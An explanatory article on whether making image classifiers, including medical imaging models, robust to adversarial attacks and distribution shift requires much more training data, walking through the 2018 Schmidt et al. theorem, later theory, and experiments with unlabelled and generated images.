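# Does making large AI models more robust require much more training data?

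## What counts as robustness, and what counts as more data

In machine learning, robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when its inputs change in ways that should not change the answer. For example, a robust model should still recognise a stop sign in fog, or a tumour in an image from a different scanner. Many models that do well on familiar data do worse after such changes, and a common view is that they need more training data, perhaps vastly more. Much of the support for this view comes from a 2018 theorem showing that a classifier that withstands small changes designed to fool it can need far more examples than an ordinary one. Whether this also applies to today's large models, and to medicine, where data are scarce, depends partly on definitions. Both "robustness" and "more data" can mean several things, and people often mistake evidence about one meaning for evidence about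 another.

### Training, testing and foundation models

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large model has billions of them. Training means feeding the function examples and gradually adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. In the simplest case, every example has a label that gives the right answer, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. A big enough model can memorise its training examples, so developers hold some data back as a test set and measure accuracy on that. A model generalises if it does well on examples it wasn't trained on. Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to reach a given error rate.

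Developers usually draw the training set and the test set from the same pool, such as data from the same cameras or the same hospital. Ordinary test accuracy therefore predicts little beyond how well a model will perform on similar data.

Large models are usually pretrained broadly on a very large collection of data, then fine-tuned in a smaller stage that adapts them to a task. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) pretrained an image classifier on 300 million web images, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. The classifier labelled 79.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 77.5% for a network trained only on ImageNet.

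*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses "foundation model" to mean a large network that developers pretrain on massive and diverse data and can then adapt to many tasks. The term is used more loosely in medicine. *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 67 studies of such models, and their training sets ranged from under 100,000 samples to several million. "More data" can mean more data for pretraining or for fine-tuning. Pretraining can often do without labels, while fine-tuning a diagnostic model usually needs a specialist to supply them.

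### Three kinds of robustness

Researchers use "robustness" to mean many properties. In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) identified eight concepts of robustness across 274 publications, including robustness to missing data and to wrong labels. The three kinds that matter most for data volume are robustness to adversarial examples, to natural distribution shift and to corrupted inputs.

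An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a faint pattern added to a stop sign can make a car's vision system read it as a speed limit. The attacker typically computes which small change to each pixel raises the model's error fastest, makes that change, and repeats, staying within a set limit. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) let each pixel's brightness change by at most 4/255 of its range. Changes this small made a classifier mislabel a CT image of a right kidney. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the limit. Across five sets of medical images, ordinary models had a robust accuracy of 0.04% or less.

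The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the training program attacks the current model at every step and then trains it on the resulting adversarial examples. Mouton and colleagues reached robust accuracies between 57% and 74% with this method, using roughly ten times the computing.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. The shift is natural when the inputs come from a different source and nobody has tampered with them. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), for example, studies models that learn to recognise animals in pictures from one set of wildlife cameras and are then used on pictures from cameras in new places, where the backgrounds and lighting differ. Medical models face natural shift when they are used at another hospital. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) lists staining, scanning equipment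 and institutional protocols among the things that vary. Shift that comes from how a medical image was made, and not from the patient's disease, is called acquisition shift. It is especially harmful when a model has learned a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the real cause. If one hospital supplies most of the cancer cases, a model can learn to predict cancer from that hospital's image style, which will not work at other hospitals.

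The remaining kind is corrupted inputs, such as images affected by blur, noise, fog on the lens or overcompression. These changes are milder than attacks of the same size because nobody chooses them to fool a particular model. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) applies 40 types of perturbation, 28 of them specific to medicine, to eight kinds of medical imaging. On questions about the images, the medical models lost less than 20% of their performance, while the general-purpose Gemini-2.5-flash lost 54%.

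A model can gain one kind of robustness without gaining another. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They compared how well models resisted corruptions or attacks with how well they did on a freshly collected set of unaltered photographs, in each case relative to what their ordinary accuracy would predict. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for attacks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. There were exceptions for particular shifts. For example, adversarially trained models were steadier than expected across neighbouring video frames, although ordinary models were still more accurate on one of the two video sets.

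Mouton and colleagues also found mixed results on medical images. On a set of tissue images, adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images from 24.89% to 45.78% and accuracy under attack from about zero to 57.45%, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08%. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, it did not improve accuracy on corrupted images. The experiment used images only 32 pixels on a side and no data from other hospitals, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training helps with natural shift. There is some reason for caution about assuming that it does, because the 2022 paper *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* links adversarial training to greater reliance on shortcuts.

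Developers of medical AI often do not test the kind of robustness that matters most when a model moves between hospitals. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models. They found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of the models, and tests on data from external sites for only 9.8%.

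### Accuracy under shift, and the drop

Even a single kind of robustness has two natural measures. Three hypothetical models, all built at one hospital and tested at another, can illustrate them.

| Model | Accuracy at own hospital | Accuracy at new hospital | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| B | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| C | 72% | 66% | 6 points |

Suppose B is model A retrained on ten times as many images from the same hospital. Patients at the new hospital are better off with B, which errs on 30 of every 100 where A erred on 40. B improved by the same amount at both hospitals, so its accuracy still drops as much as A's between the original hospital and the new one. Model C's accuracy drops the least, but B is still more accurate than C at the new hospital.

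A clinic choosing between the three should look at the column for the new hospital. Judging whether extra data improved robustness, as distinct from general skill, also requires each model's accuracy on ordinary data. Taori and colleagues compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% on ordinary data to 75% on shifted data with another that falls from 90% to 76%. They regard the first as more robust, although it scores a point lower on the shifted data. They propose measuring effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts.

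### Ways of counting data

The size of a medical dataset depends heavily on what is being counted. *CODE-II* (Abreu, Paixão and colleagues, 2025) describes a Brazilian collection of 2,735,269 electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from 2,093,807 patients, of whom 430,685 contributed two or more. A second recording from the same patient adds some information, but less than a recording from a new patient. Cardiologists labelled each recording with one or more of 66 diagnostic classes, and 49.9% are normal, so the number of useful examples for a rare disorder is a small fraction of the total. One telehealth network gathered all the recordings from clinics across 12 states, so the collection is close to a single source for reporting habits, but covers many sources of patients and local conditions.

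Radiology has a similar difficulty. Vergara-Richart and colleagues had to measure some datasets in slices (flat images) and others in whole scans. They call a dataset large if it has more than one million slices, and small if it has fewer than 10,000 scans. A hypothetical collection of 5,000 CT scans with 300 slices each would be small when measured in scans but large when measured in slices, because it contains 1.5 million of them.

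Labels are a separate quantity, and they vary in quality. Sun and colleagues used 300 million images with 375 million labels. An algorithm assigned the labels from web signals, and about 20% of them are wrong. Abreu and colleagues, by contrast, standardised the diagnoses in their recordings. A network pretrained on those recordings did better on two outside collections than alternatives pretrained on larger datasets.

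The number of sources matters most for natural shift. Developers train pathology models on small tiles cut from whole-slide images, which are digitised microscope slides of tissue. A model can't learn that the shade of pink is irrelevant from a million tiles from one hospital, because they share a staining recipe and perhaps a single scanner. It could learn this from the same number of tiles if fifty hospitals supplied 20,000 each, because the set would include many examples of different shades. The wildlife-camera experiments in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* support this. Training on a quarter, half and all of the images from each location gave 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4% accuracy at new locations, so the last doubling added less than half a point.

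Two brain-imaging studies show why this should not become a rule. In *Fighting the scanner effect in brain MRI segmentation* (2022), the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar sites faded as the number of training sites rose from 1 to 70, but each site added 15 scans, so the total amount of data rose too. *Deep Learning-Based Diffusion MRI Tractography* (2025) kept the amount of data fixed, comparing a model trained on 20 people from six sites with one trained on 20 people from a single site. On the other five sites, the six-site model scored 64.9 and the single-site model 63.1 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the reference. The six-site model also scored 1.7 points higher on patients from the single site, so little of its small advantage on the other five can have come from familiarity with their scanners.

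Variety can also mean different types of image. *BioVFM-21M* (2025) reports that a hundredfold increase in biomedical pretraining images improved average diagnostic performance by 0.2%, while adding more imaging types improved it by 0.97%. These scores come from ordinary diagnostic tasks and don't directly measure robustness.

Finally, developers can make data, either by producing synthetic images with a generative model or by augmenting real images, which means using a program to flip, crop, recolour or blur copies of them. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) compares augmentation with collecting more real images. The researchers trained models with and without augmentation on datasets of many sizes, fitted a curve to each series, and used the curves to estimate how many extra real images the model without augmentation would need to match the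 augmented one. At 50,000 real images, a varied mix of alterations was worth about 100,000 more. The benefit of that mix shrank quickly as real data increased, whereas mirror-flipping alone kept helping up to about 350,000 real images. On corrupted test images, the stronger alterations helped more than any number of additional ordinary photographs. Augmentation may also reduce the need for data from more hospitals. In *Domain generalization in deep learning for contrast-enhanced imaging* (2021), going from one to four heart-MRI centres helped a model trained without augmentation but not one trained with it.

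A data-centric approach changes which data a model sees, or how developers label, balance or alter them. It is an alternative to adding more data, and much of the evidence on robustness mixes the two.

### From a slope to a multiple of the data

A scaling law is a fitted equation that predicts performance from the amount of data, the size of the model or the computing power. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the usual form as a power law, in which each tenfold increase in data multiplies the loss (the error measure that training reduces) by the same factor. A simpler form often fits accuracy over a limited range. Sun and colleagues found that performance on vision tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of pretraining images, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points.

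Write N for the number of examples and s for the points gained per tenfold increase:

accuracy = a + s × log₁₀(N)

Multiplying the data by k adds s × log₁₀(k) points. To gain g points one therefore needs log₁₀(k) = g/s, or

k = 10^(g/s)

With s = 5 and g = 10, the gain takes 10², or 100, times the data. This multiple is very sensitive to the slope, s. The same gain takes 10 times the data at s = 10 and 100,000 times at s = 2, which is more data than will ever be available for most medical problems.

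Under this formula, more data doesn't shrink the drop from ordinary accuracy to accuracy under shift if both rise at the same rate. If ordinary accuracy rises 5 points with each tenfold increase in data and accuracy under shift rises 7, the drop shrinks by 2 points each time, and eliminating a 10-point drop would take 100,000 times the data.

Such figures should be treated with caution. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, so the straight-line trend must eventually flatten, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* warns that fitted exponents need not be universal and can change with how the data are prepared. The slope also depends on what the added data contain. In *ACE-Brain-0.6*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to locate objects in images on successive releases of a dataset, which grew from 0.26 to 1.55 million samples. The model's average score rose by 2.4 points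 per doubling, or about 8 points per tenfold increase, so gaining 10 points would take about 18 times the data. But each release also added new tasks or new kinds of image. When they doubled an early release using only its existing sources, the score rose by less than one point. They conclude that the gains came from broader coverage rather than from the number of examples. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from a single run whose score was within a point of that for the release that did add new sources.

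### A strong and a weak form of the claim

The strong claim is that robustness always needs far more data than ordinary accuracy does. The weak claim is that robustness needs far more data for some kinds of robustness, some kinds of data and some training methods. People who cite the 2018 theorem in passing tend to treat the weak claim as if it were the strong one.

The survey *It Is All About Data* comes close to the strong form for adversarial examples. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) drew on 77 papers and concluded that accurate and robust models need more training samples than models that are only accurate. They also note that most of the experiments use only images and most of the proofs assume simple artificial distributions. Even among those distributions, bell-shaped data requires more samples than data made of yes-or-no features, and this variation favours the weak form.

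Mouton and colleagues raised robust accuracy on tissue images from about zero to 57.45% without adding any images, but this doesn't refute the strong form of the claim. The ordinary model reached 88.55% on unaltered images from the same training set, and raising robust accuracy to that level might well take many more images. The comparison has to be at equal error rates, because sample complexity is the amount of data needed to reach a given error rate. Defenders of the strong form still need evidence that the gains come from the amount of data rather than its variety or the training method. Method alone can matter a good deal. In *MedFM-Robust*, models that outline organs and lesions lost nearly twice as much performance under perturbation when the developers fine-tuned them with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, as when they fine-tuned the whole network.

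## 2018: the proof that robust classification can need far more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) questioned whether a training set large enough for ordinary accuracy was also large enough for robustness, as most early work on adversarial examples had assumed. They compared how many training examples each goal required on artificial data simple enough for exact proofs, then looked for the same pattern in real images.

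### The Gaussian model

In their main model, each input x is a list of d numbers, like the pixel values of an image. There are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The first is centred on a list of numbers θ and the second on its opposite, −θ. A coin flip picks the class, and every coordinate then receives independent bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise with standard deviation σ:

x = yθ + noise

The length of θ is √d, so a typical coordinate has size about 1. The learner sees n labelled examples and has to work out θ from them.

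The attacker may change each coordinate of a new input by at most ε. Robust error is the share of inputs for which at least one permitted change produces a wrong answer.

Ordinary classification here needs only one labelled example to reach an error of 1%, if σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4). The learner multiplies the example by its label to get a list of weights w. To classify a new input x, it multiplies the matching coordinates of w and x and adds the results. The sign of the sum gives the class.

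Robust classification takes more. Schmidt and colleagues prove that averaging n examples in this way brings robust error down to 1% when n is at least a constant times ε²√d, for attacks up to ε = 1/4. (If ε is below about d^(−1/4)/4, one example is still enough.) They also prove a lower bound: with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has a robust error close to 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The number of examples needed therefore lies between two limits that differ only by constants and the log d factor:

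c × ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ C × ε²√d

The lower bound holds for any type of model and any amount of computing.

### Why the attacker gains so much

A made-up case shows why robust classification can need more examples. Let d = 10,000, let every coordinate of θ be +1 or −1, and let σ = 6. A learner with one example has a very poor estimate of θ, because each coordinate is off by about 6 when its true size is only 1. Its ordinary accuracy is still excellent. On a new input from the positive class, the true signal adds 1 to the score for each coordinate, or 10,000 in total. The errors raise the score in some coordinates and lower it in others, so they mostly cancel, leaving a random error of around 3,650 in either direction. The score has the wrong sign about 3 times in 1,000.

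The attacker can stop the errors from cancelling by lowering each input coordinate by ε where its weight is positive and raising it by ε where its weight is negative. Each change reduces the score, and the reduction is largest for large weights, which are usually the ones with the largest errors. With ε = 1/4, the attack lowers the score by about 12,100, which is more than the whole signal, and the classifier gets most inputs wrong. If the learner averages five examples instead, the error in each coordinate falls from 6 to about 2.7. The attack then lowers the score by about 5,700, and robust error is below 1%.

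Averaging n examples generally leaves an error of about σ/√n in each coordinate. The attack removes roughly ε times that error from a signal of 1, so the learner needs n to be larger than about ε²σ². Noise cancels more when there are more coordinates, so one-example learning can tolerate σ up to a limit proportional to d^(1/4). At that limit, σ² is proportional to √d, so the number of examples needed for robustness grows with √d. If the noise stayed fixed while d grew, this part of the gap would not grow.

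The lower bound has to cover every algorithm, so it needs another argument. Schmidt and colleagues treat θ as random. Given n examples, new positive inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution centered on m, a shrunken average of the examples, and new negative inputs follow an identical distribution centered on −m. When n is small, m is small too. If every coordinate of m is within ε of zero, the attacker can subtract m from every positive input and add it to every negative one. The two distributions then coincide, and no classifier can tell them apart. The log d factor arises because even the largest coordinate of m must stay within ε. The attack is a single fixed change for each class, so it works against every classifier trained on those examples. Attacks on real neural networks often transfer between models in a similar way.

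### A growth rate, not a forecast

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072 numbers, so √d is about 55. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for neural networks, has d = 150,528, so √d is about 388. The larger image has 49 times as many pixels, and its √d is 7 times as large.

The theorem describes how the requirement grows with d, but the constants in the proofs are too loose to give a useful number at any particular size. It therefore doesn't show that a robust classifier for the larger images needs 388 times as much data as an ordinary one. At ε = 1/4, the upper bound guarantees success with about 222 examples for the small image and 1,552 for the large one. The lower bound in the appendix is ε²σ² / (8 log d). Even with σ as high as d^(1/4), this is about 0.05 examples for the small image and 0.25 for the large one, so it rules out nothing at these sizes. It doesn't reach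 one example until d is about four million. The true requirement is somewhere between the bounds, as the made-up case with five examples suggests.

The model also differs from photographs because each coordinate has its own independent noise, whereas neighbouring pixels are strongly related. A sharper picture of the same cat doesn't contain 49 times as many independent clues. Schmidt and colleagues mention two reasons the bound might not hold for real images: the noise may be much smaller than in their model, or a learner may have prior information about θ. Prior information could help because the bound is an average over all the values θ might take, so an algorithm could do well on the values that occur in practice while failing on most others.

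### Binary data and thresholding

The same paper contains a second model in which the need for extra examples can disappear. Every coordinate is either +1 or −1, like the pixels of a black-and-white image. The two classes have exactly opposite patterns, and each coordinate of an example matches its class pattern with probability 1/2 + τ. If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one example is again enough for 1% ordinary error.

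Linear classifiers, which score inputs with a weighted sum, again need many more examples to be robust. The number required grows as ε²d / log d. In this model, linear classifiers can only withstand attacks of about size τ, and for attacks of that size the requirement is roughly √d, as in the Gaussian model.

A small change to the classifier removes the need for extra examples. Before scoring an input, the modified classifier rounds every coordinate to +1 if it is zero or more and to −1 otherwise. If the attacker lowers a coordinate from 1 to 0.1, rounding restores it to 1. Rounding undoes any attack with ε below 1, so one example is enough for 1% robust error.

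This is a counterexample to the claim that robustness always needs far more data. The two models are about equally easy for ordinary classification, but one has a large robustness gap for every possible method, while the other has a gap only for linear classifiers. The rounding step works because its designer knew that no genuine input has a value between −1 and +1.

### The experiments on images

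Schmidt and colleagues ran experiments on three public image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They trained networks on random subsets of increasing size, with and without adversarial training. For each subset size and attack strength, they kept the best result across their training settings.

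On all three collections, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more training images than reaching the same accuracy on unaltered images. The evidence is clearest for SVHN, because it has more than 600,000 training images. Ordinary accuracy levelled off there with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified all the training images correctly even under attack, so it was evidently large enough to be robust on images it had seen. On new images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack, the best published robust accuracy at the time. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 may be too small for training a standard network robustly.

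That is a reasonable reading, but the subset experiments don't establish it. They only removed images from CIFAR-10, so they don't show what a larger collection would do. A wide gap between training and test performance can also mean that the training method memorises too readily. The experiments measure how much data these networks and this kind of adversarial training need, whereas the theorem covers every possible method.

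On MNIST, a change of method greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness. The digits are nearly black and white, so the researchers replaced the network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer modelled on the rounding step. For moderate attacks (ε = 0.1), this gave nearly the best robust accuracy then known, with no other change to the network or its training. The original network could have learned such a layer by itself, so the benefit came from building in the knowledge that the pixels are nearly black or white. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference.

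### Which data show the gap

Later theorists asked how much of the result depended on the particular model. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) kept the two bell-shaped classes but allowed any distance between them, any pattern of noise and many types of attack. They criticised the 2018 analysis for covering only a special low-noise regime and for assuming a random θ.

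One of their examples compares two pairs of classes that are equally easy to tell apart without an attacker. The classes in the first pair differ slightly in all d coordinates, while those in the second differ in only one. An attacker who can change each coordinate by a small amount, 6/√d, can remove the difference in the first pair, and no amount of data will help. The same attacker barely affects the second pair when d is large.

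They compare how far a learner's error exceeds the lowest possible error with and without an attacker. In both cases this excess shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so if an attack makes it ten times larger, the learner needs ten times as many examples to reach the same excess as before. For attacks limited by their total length, the increase in examples needed ranges from a constant factor when the attack is weak to a factor exponential in d when the attack is strong and the classes are far apart. The exponential factor arises partly because ordinary classification of distant classes already has a tiny error, which almost any attack makes many times larger.

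The learning method also matters in this setting. In a simulation with 50 coordinates, Dan and colleagues compared the simple average that Schmidt and colleagues used with an estimator that takes the attack into account. As the number of examples increased, the simple average's robust error levelled off above the lowest possible value, while the other estimator kept improving.

Bell-shaped classes always overlap to some extent, but real categories may not. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that in four image datasets, images from different classes differ by much more than attackers usually change an image. It proves that when classes are separated this way, a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. The proof doesn't establish how many examples it would take to find one.

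*Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) answers that question for linear classifiers. Suppose there is just enough room between the classes for one boundary that withstands attacks of size r. Many boundaries give perfect ordinary accuracy, and a learner can find a good one with a number of examples that doesn't depend on d. To find the only perfectly robust boundary, the learner must see inputs close to the edges of both classes, and in the worst case the number of examples needed grows in proportion to d. This gap is even larger than the 2018 one, even though the best possible error is zero with or without an attacker.

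If the classes are further apart than this, the dependence on d can disappear. When a margin γ remains between the classes even after the attack, the number of examples needed for a given robust error depends on (Δ/γ)², where Δ is the overall spread of the data. A simple form of adversarial training achieves this by adjusting the boundary only when it misclassifies an altered example.

This result applies to flat boundaries, and classes can be far apart without any flat boundary separating them. It therefore does not show that the wide separation between classes of photographs makes robustness easier to achieve. Xiong and colleagues add in their survey that there is no standard way to measure separation in a real dataset, which makes it hard to tell which of these theorems applies to a given task.

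### When more data widens the gap or hurts

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that extra training data can widen the performance gap between an adversarially trained model and an ordinary one on unaltered test inputs. This gap is the ordinary performance lost through adversarial training, and Mouton and colleagues saw a similar loss on tissue images. It does not measure robust accuracy.

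In their version of the Gaussian model, the outcome depends on how ε compares with μ, the distance from zero to a class centre in each coordinate. If ε is smaller than μ, the gap first grows with more data and later shrinks towards zero. The growing stage can be short. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, it lasts for at least the first 5 examples when ε = 0.5, and for at least the first 23 when ε = 0.95. It becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ. If ε is larger than μ, the gap keeps growing towards a fixed limit.

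*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) shows that the robust model's performance on unaltered inputs can also get worse in absolute terms as training data is added. When the model is trained against a weak attacker, more data always reduces its error on these inputs. With a medium attacker, the error can fall, rise for a while and then fall again. With a strong one, it rises once the training set passes a certain size.

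In one dimension, with the paper's loss function, training only determines whether the weight is positive or negative. Ordinary training uses the sign of the average of the examples, each multiplied by its label. Adversarial training first moves that average towards zero by ε, and past zero if it was closer than that. If μ = 1 and ε = 1.2, a large training set gives an average close to 1, the shift takes it to about −0.2, and the weight gets the wrong sign. A small training set gives a noisier average, which often produces the right sign by luck. With σ = 2, the sign is right 63% of the time after one example and only 16% after 100.

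The strong-attacker result is less alarming than it sounds, because an attacker with ε larger than μ can push a typical member of one class past the midpoint. Robust classification is therefore hopeless in that model, and more data only makes the classifier fit an unachievable goal more closely. The medium case is more worrying because the attack there is still weaker than the signal. In a small simulation with a support vector machine, another type of classifier, Min and colleagues found that error on unaltered inputs rose with more data at ε = 0.7, although the class centres were 1 away from zero in each coordinate. The theorem behind the three cases holds in any number of dimensions, but only for a linear classifier with a very simple loss function, and the simulations have only one or two dimensions. The results show that such harm is possible but are little evidence of how common it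 is in large networks.

Both papers misquote the 2018 bound as order d when it is order √d. For a 224 by 224 colour image, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388.

### Unlabelled data, natural shift and pretraining

The 2018 theorem gives a lower bound on the number of labelled examples needed when the learner has nothing else to learn from. It leaves open whether unlabelled data could replace most of the labels. Several groups argued the following year that it could.

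The theorem covers distribution shift only in a narrow sense. Schmidt and colleagues point out that their lower bound still holds if the attacker, instead of changing individual inputs, moves the centre of each class by at most ε per coordinate between training and use. The bound applies to the most damaging shift of that size. The shift caused by a new camera or a new hospital is not chosen to do the most damage, so it may be much easier to withstand than an attack of the same size. It may also be far larger than ε, or change the data in ways that moving the class centres cannot describe. The theorem gives no figure for how many examples a model would need in either case.

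The theorem also doesn't cover pretrained models. Its proof assumes that the learner starts with only a broad bell curve for where θ lies and gets all other information from the n examples. A model pretrained on millions of other images may already encode a good deal about which features separate the classes. In that case, the theorem sets no minimum number of examples for fine-tuning. It also doesn't show that pretraining supplies the information needed for robustness, since features that help ordinary accuracy can still be easy to attack.

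## 2019 to 2024: unlabelled, generated and web-scale images in adversarial training

In the six years after the 2018 theorem, researchers tried to get the extra examples without paying for labels, first from unlabelled photographs and later from generative models and the web. Most of this work used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and assumed an attacker who can change each colour value of a pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests the resulting models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, so results from different years are comparable.

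### Unlabelled images

Training a classifier to give the same answer for an image and for slightly altered copies of it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, therefore proposed using extra images without labels. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
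2. Use it to assign labels, known as pseudo-labels, to the unlabelled images.
3. Train a new classifier on both sets of images with adversarial training.

The loss in the third step has two parts. The first penalises wrong answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any difference between the classifier's predictions for an image and for the most damaging altered copy the training program can find. Only the first part uses labels, which limits the harm from a wrong pseudo-label.

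Carmon and colleagues proved that this approach works in the Gaussian model of 2018, with d coordinates and an attack limit of ε. Suppose n₀ labelled examples are enough to bring ordinary error down to one third. If every example has a label, a simple average reaches a robust error of 0.1% with

n = 4 × n₀ × ε²√(d/n₀)

examples. Self-training reaches the same robust error with only n₀ labelled examples, plus

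ñ = 288 × n₀ × ε²√(d/n₀)

unlabelled ones. (Both results require ε²√(d/n₀) to be larger than some constant.)

This works even if a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong. The final classifier averages the unlabelled examples, each multiplied by its pseudo-label. A correctly labelled example adds the true class centre and a wrongly labelled one subtracts it, so the average contains 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of the class centre, plus noise that shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows. The linear classifier depends only on the direction of its weights, so a weak signal with very little noise is enough.

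The theorem's requirement for more examples still holds, but the extra ones no longer need labels. The guarantee for self-training requires 72 times as many examples as the fully labelled version, although the constants are loose. The guarantee also assumes that every unlabelled example belongs to one of the two classes. If half of them are noise, the learner needs twice as many relevant examples, and therefore four times as many in total.

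CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, which already offered a large supply of unlabelled images. Most of those images don't belong to any of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the ten classes plus an eleventh for everything else. They used it to choose 50,000 new images for each class and excluded any that were close to a test image.

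Adding these 500,000 images gave 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack tested, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier model trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Ordinary accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. RobustBench later measured 59.53% and 53.08% for the same two models under AutoAttack, so the gain remained under stronger attacks. The extra images improved robustness only with adversarial training, since self-training on them without it gave 96.4% ordinary accuracy but 0% under attack.

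The first 100,000 extra images provided about half the gain of all 500,000, although this trend is uncertain because the training was difficult to tune. Training with only 8,000 CIFAR-10 labels plus the unlabelled set gave higher robust accuracy than training with all 50,000 labels and no extra images.

SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, allowed a more direct test of how much labels matter because its 531,000 extra training images come with labels that researchers can hide. Adversarial training on the 73,000 core images gave 75.3% accuracy under attacks of up to 4/255. Adding the extra images without their labels raised accuracy to 86.0%, and including the labels raised it only to 86.4%, so nearly all of the benefit came from the images themselves.

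All these figures depend on the attacks tried, and a stronger attack might lower them. Carmon and colleagues therefore also trained models with random noise, using a method that can prove that no attack within a limit will change a given answer. Unlabelled images also helped with this method, raising the share of test images with a correct and guaranteed answer at a limit of 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%.

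*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) independently proposed a similar method, also using Tiny Images, and reported comparable gains. Its model scores 56.03% on RobustBench.

### Images generated from the training set

Few datasets have a reserve of similar unlabelled images. In 2021 researchers began to train generative models on the original 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, sample a million or more new images from each model, and use these in adversarial training. The most successful generators were diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a realistic image in many small steps.

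RobustBench has results for WideResNet-70-16, a large network with 267 million parameters, trained with several kinds of extra data. The attack limit is 8/255 for all these results.

| Year | Images added to the 50,000 originals | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 57.14% |
| 2020 | Extra real images | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 1 million generated | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | 66.10% |
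| 2023 | 50 million generated | 70.69% |

The first two results come from one 2020 paper. The third is from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), and the fourth is from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021). The last is from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023). Training methods also improved between these papers, so the images don't account for all of the differences.

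The quality of the generated images seems to have mattered more than their number. Going from 1 million to 100 million images in 2021 added about two points, while 50 million images from the better generator of 2023 added another four and a half. The same pattern appears with a smaller network, WideResNet-28-10, which reached 63.38% with 100 million of the older images and 67.31% with 20 million of the newer ones. Real images also had some advantage over early generated ones. In the 2021 paper that reported 64.20% with a million generated images, the same network reached 66.56% with extra real images.

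The usual explanation for why generated images help is that they reduce overfitting. In a long run on the original images alone, the network trains on each one a thousand times or more, and it learns to withstand attacks on those images without becoming robust on new ones. With tens of millions of generated images, it rarely trains on the same one many times, so memorising them is much harder. A generator trained only on the originals has no further information about what cats or trucks look like, but it can supply plausible variations because its design and training build in assumptions about how images vary. The classifier benefits from those assumptions, much as the 2018 digit classifier benefited from a built-in thresholding layer.

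In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, on different proportions of original and generated images. With original images alone, its accuracy was 56.85% under a 40-step attack and 77.16% without an attack. With nine generated images for every original, these figures rose to 73.77% and 94.40%. A model trained only on generated images reached 73.56% under attack. Transformers overfit small datasets easily, so the effect may be smaller for other networks.

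The theorem counts only the examples a learner receives from outside. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 is part of the learning method, so by the theorem's count the sample stayed at 50,000 while robust accuracy on the same network rose from about 57% to 71%. Much of the apparent shortage of data in the 2018 experiments was therefore a weakness of the training methods. This doesn't contradict the theorem, but it makes the low robust accuracy of early CIFAR-10 models weaker evidence that the theorem describes real images.

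### A scaling law for robustness

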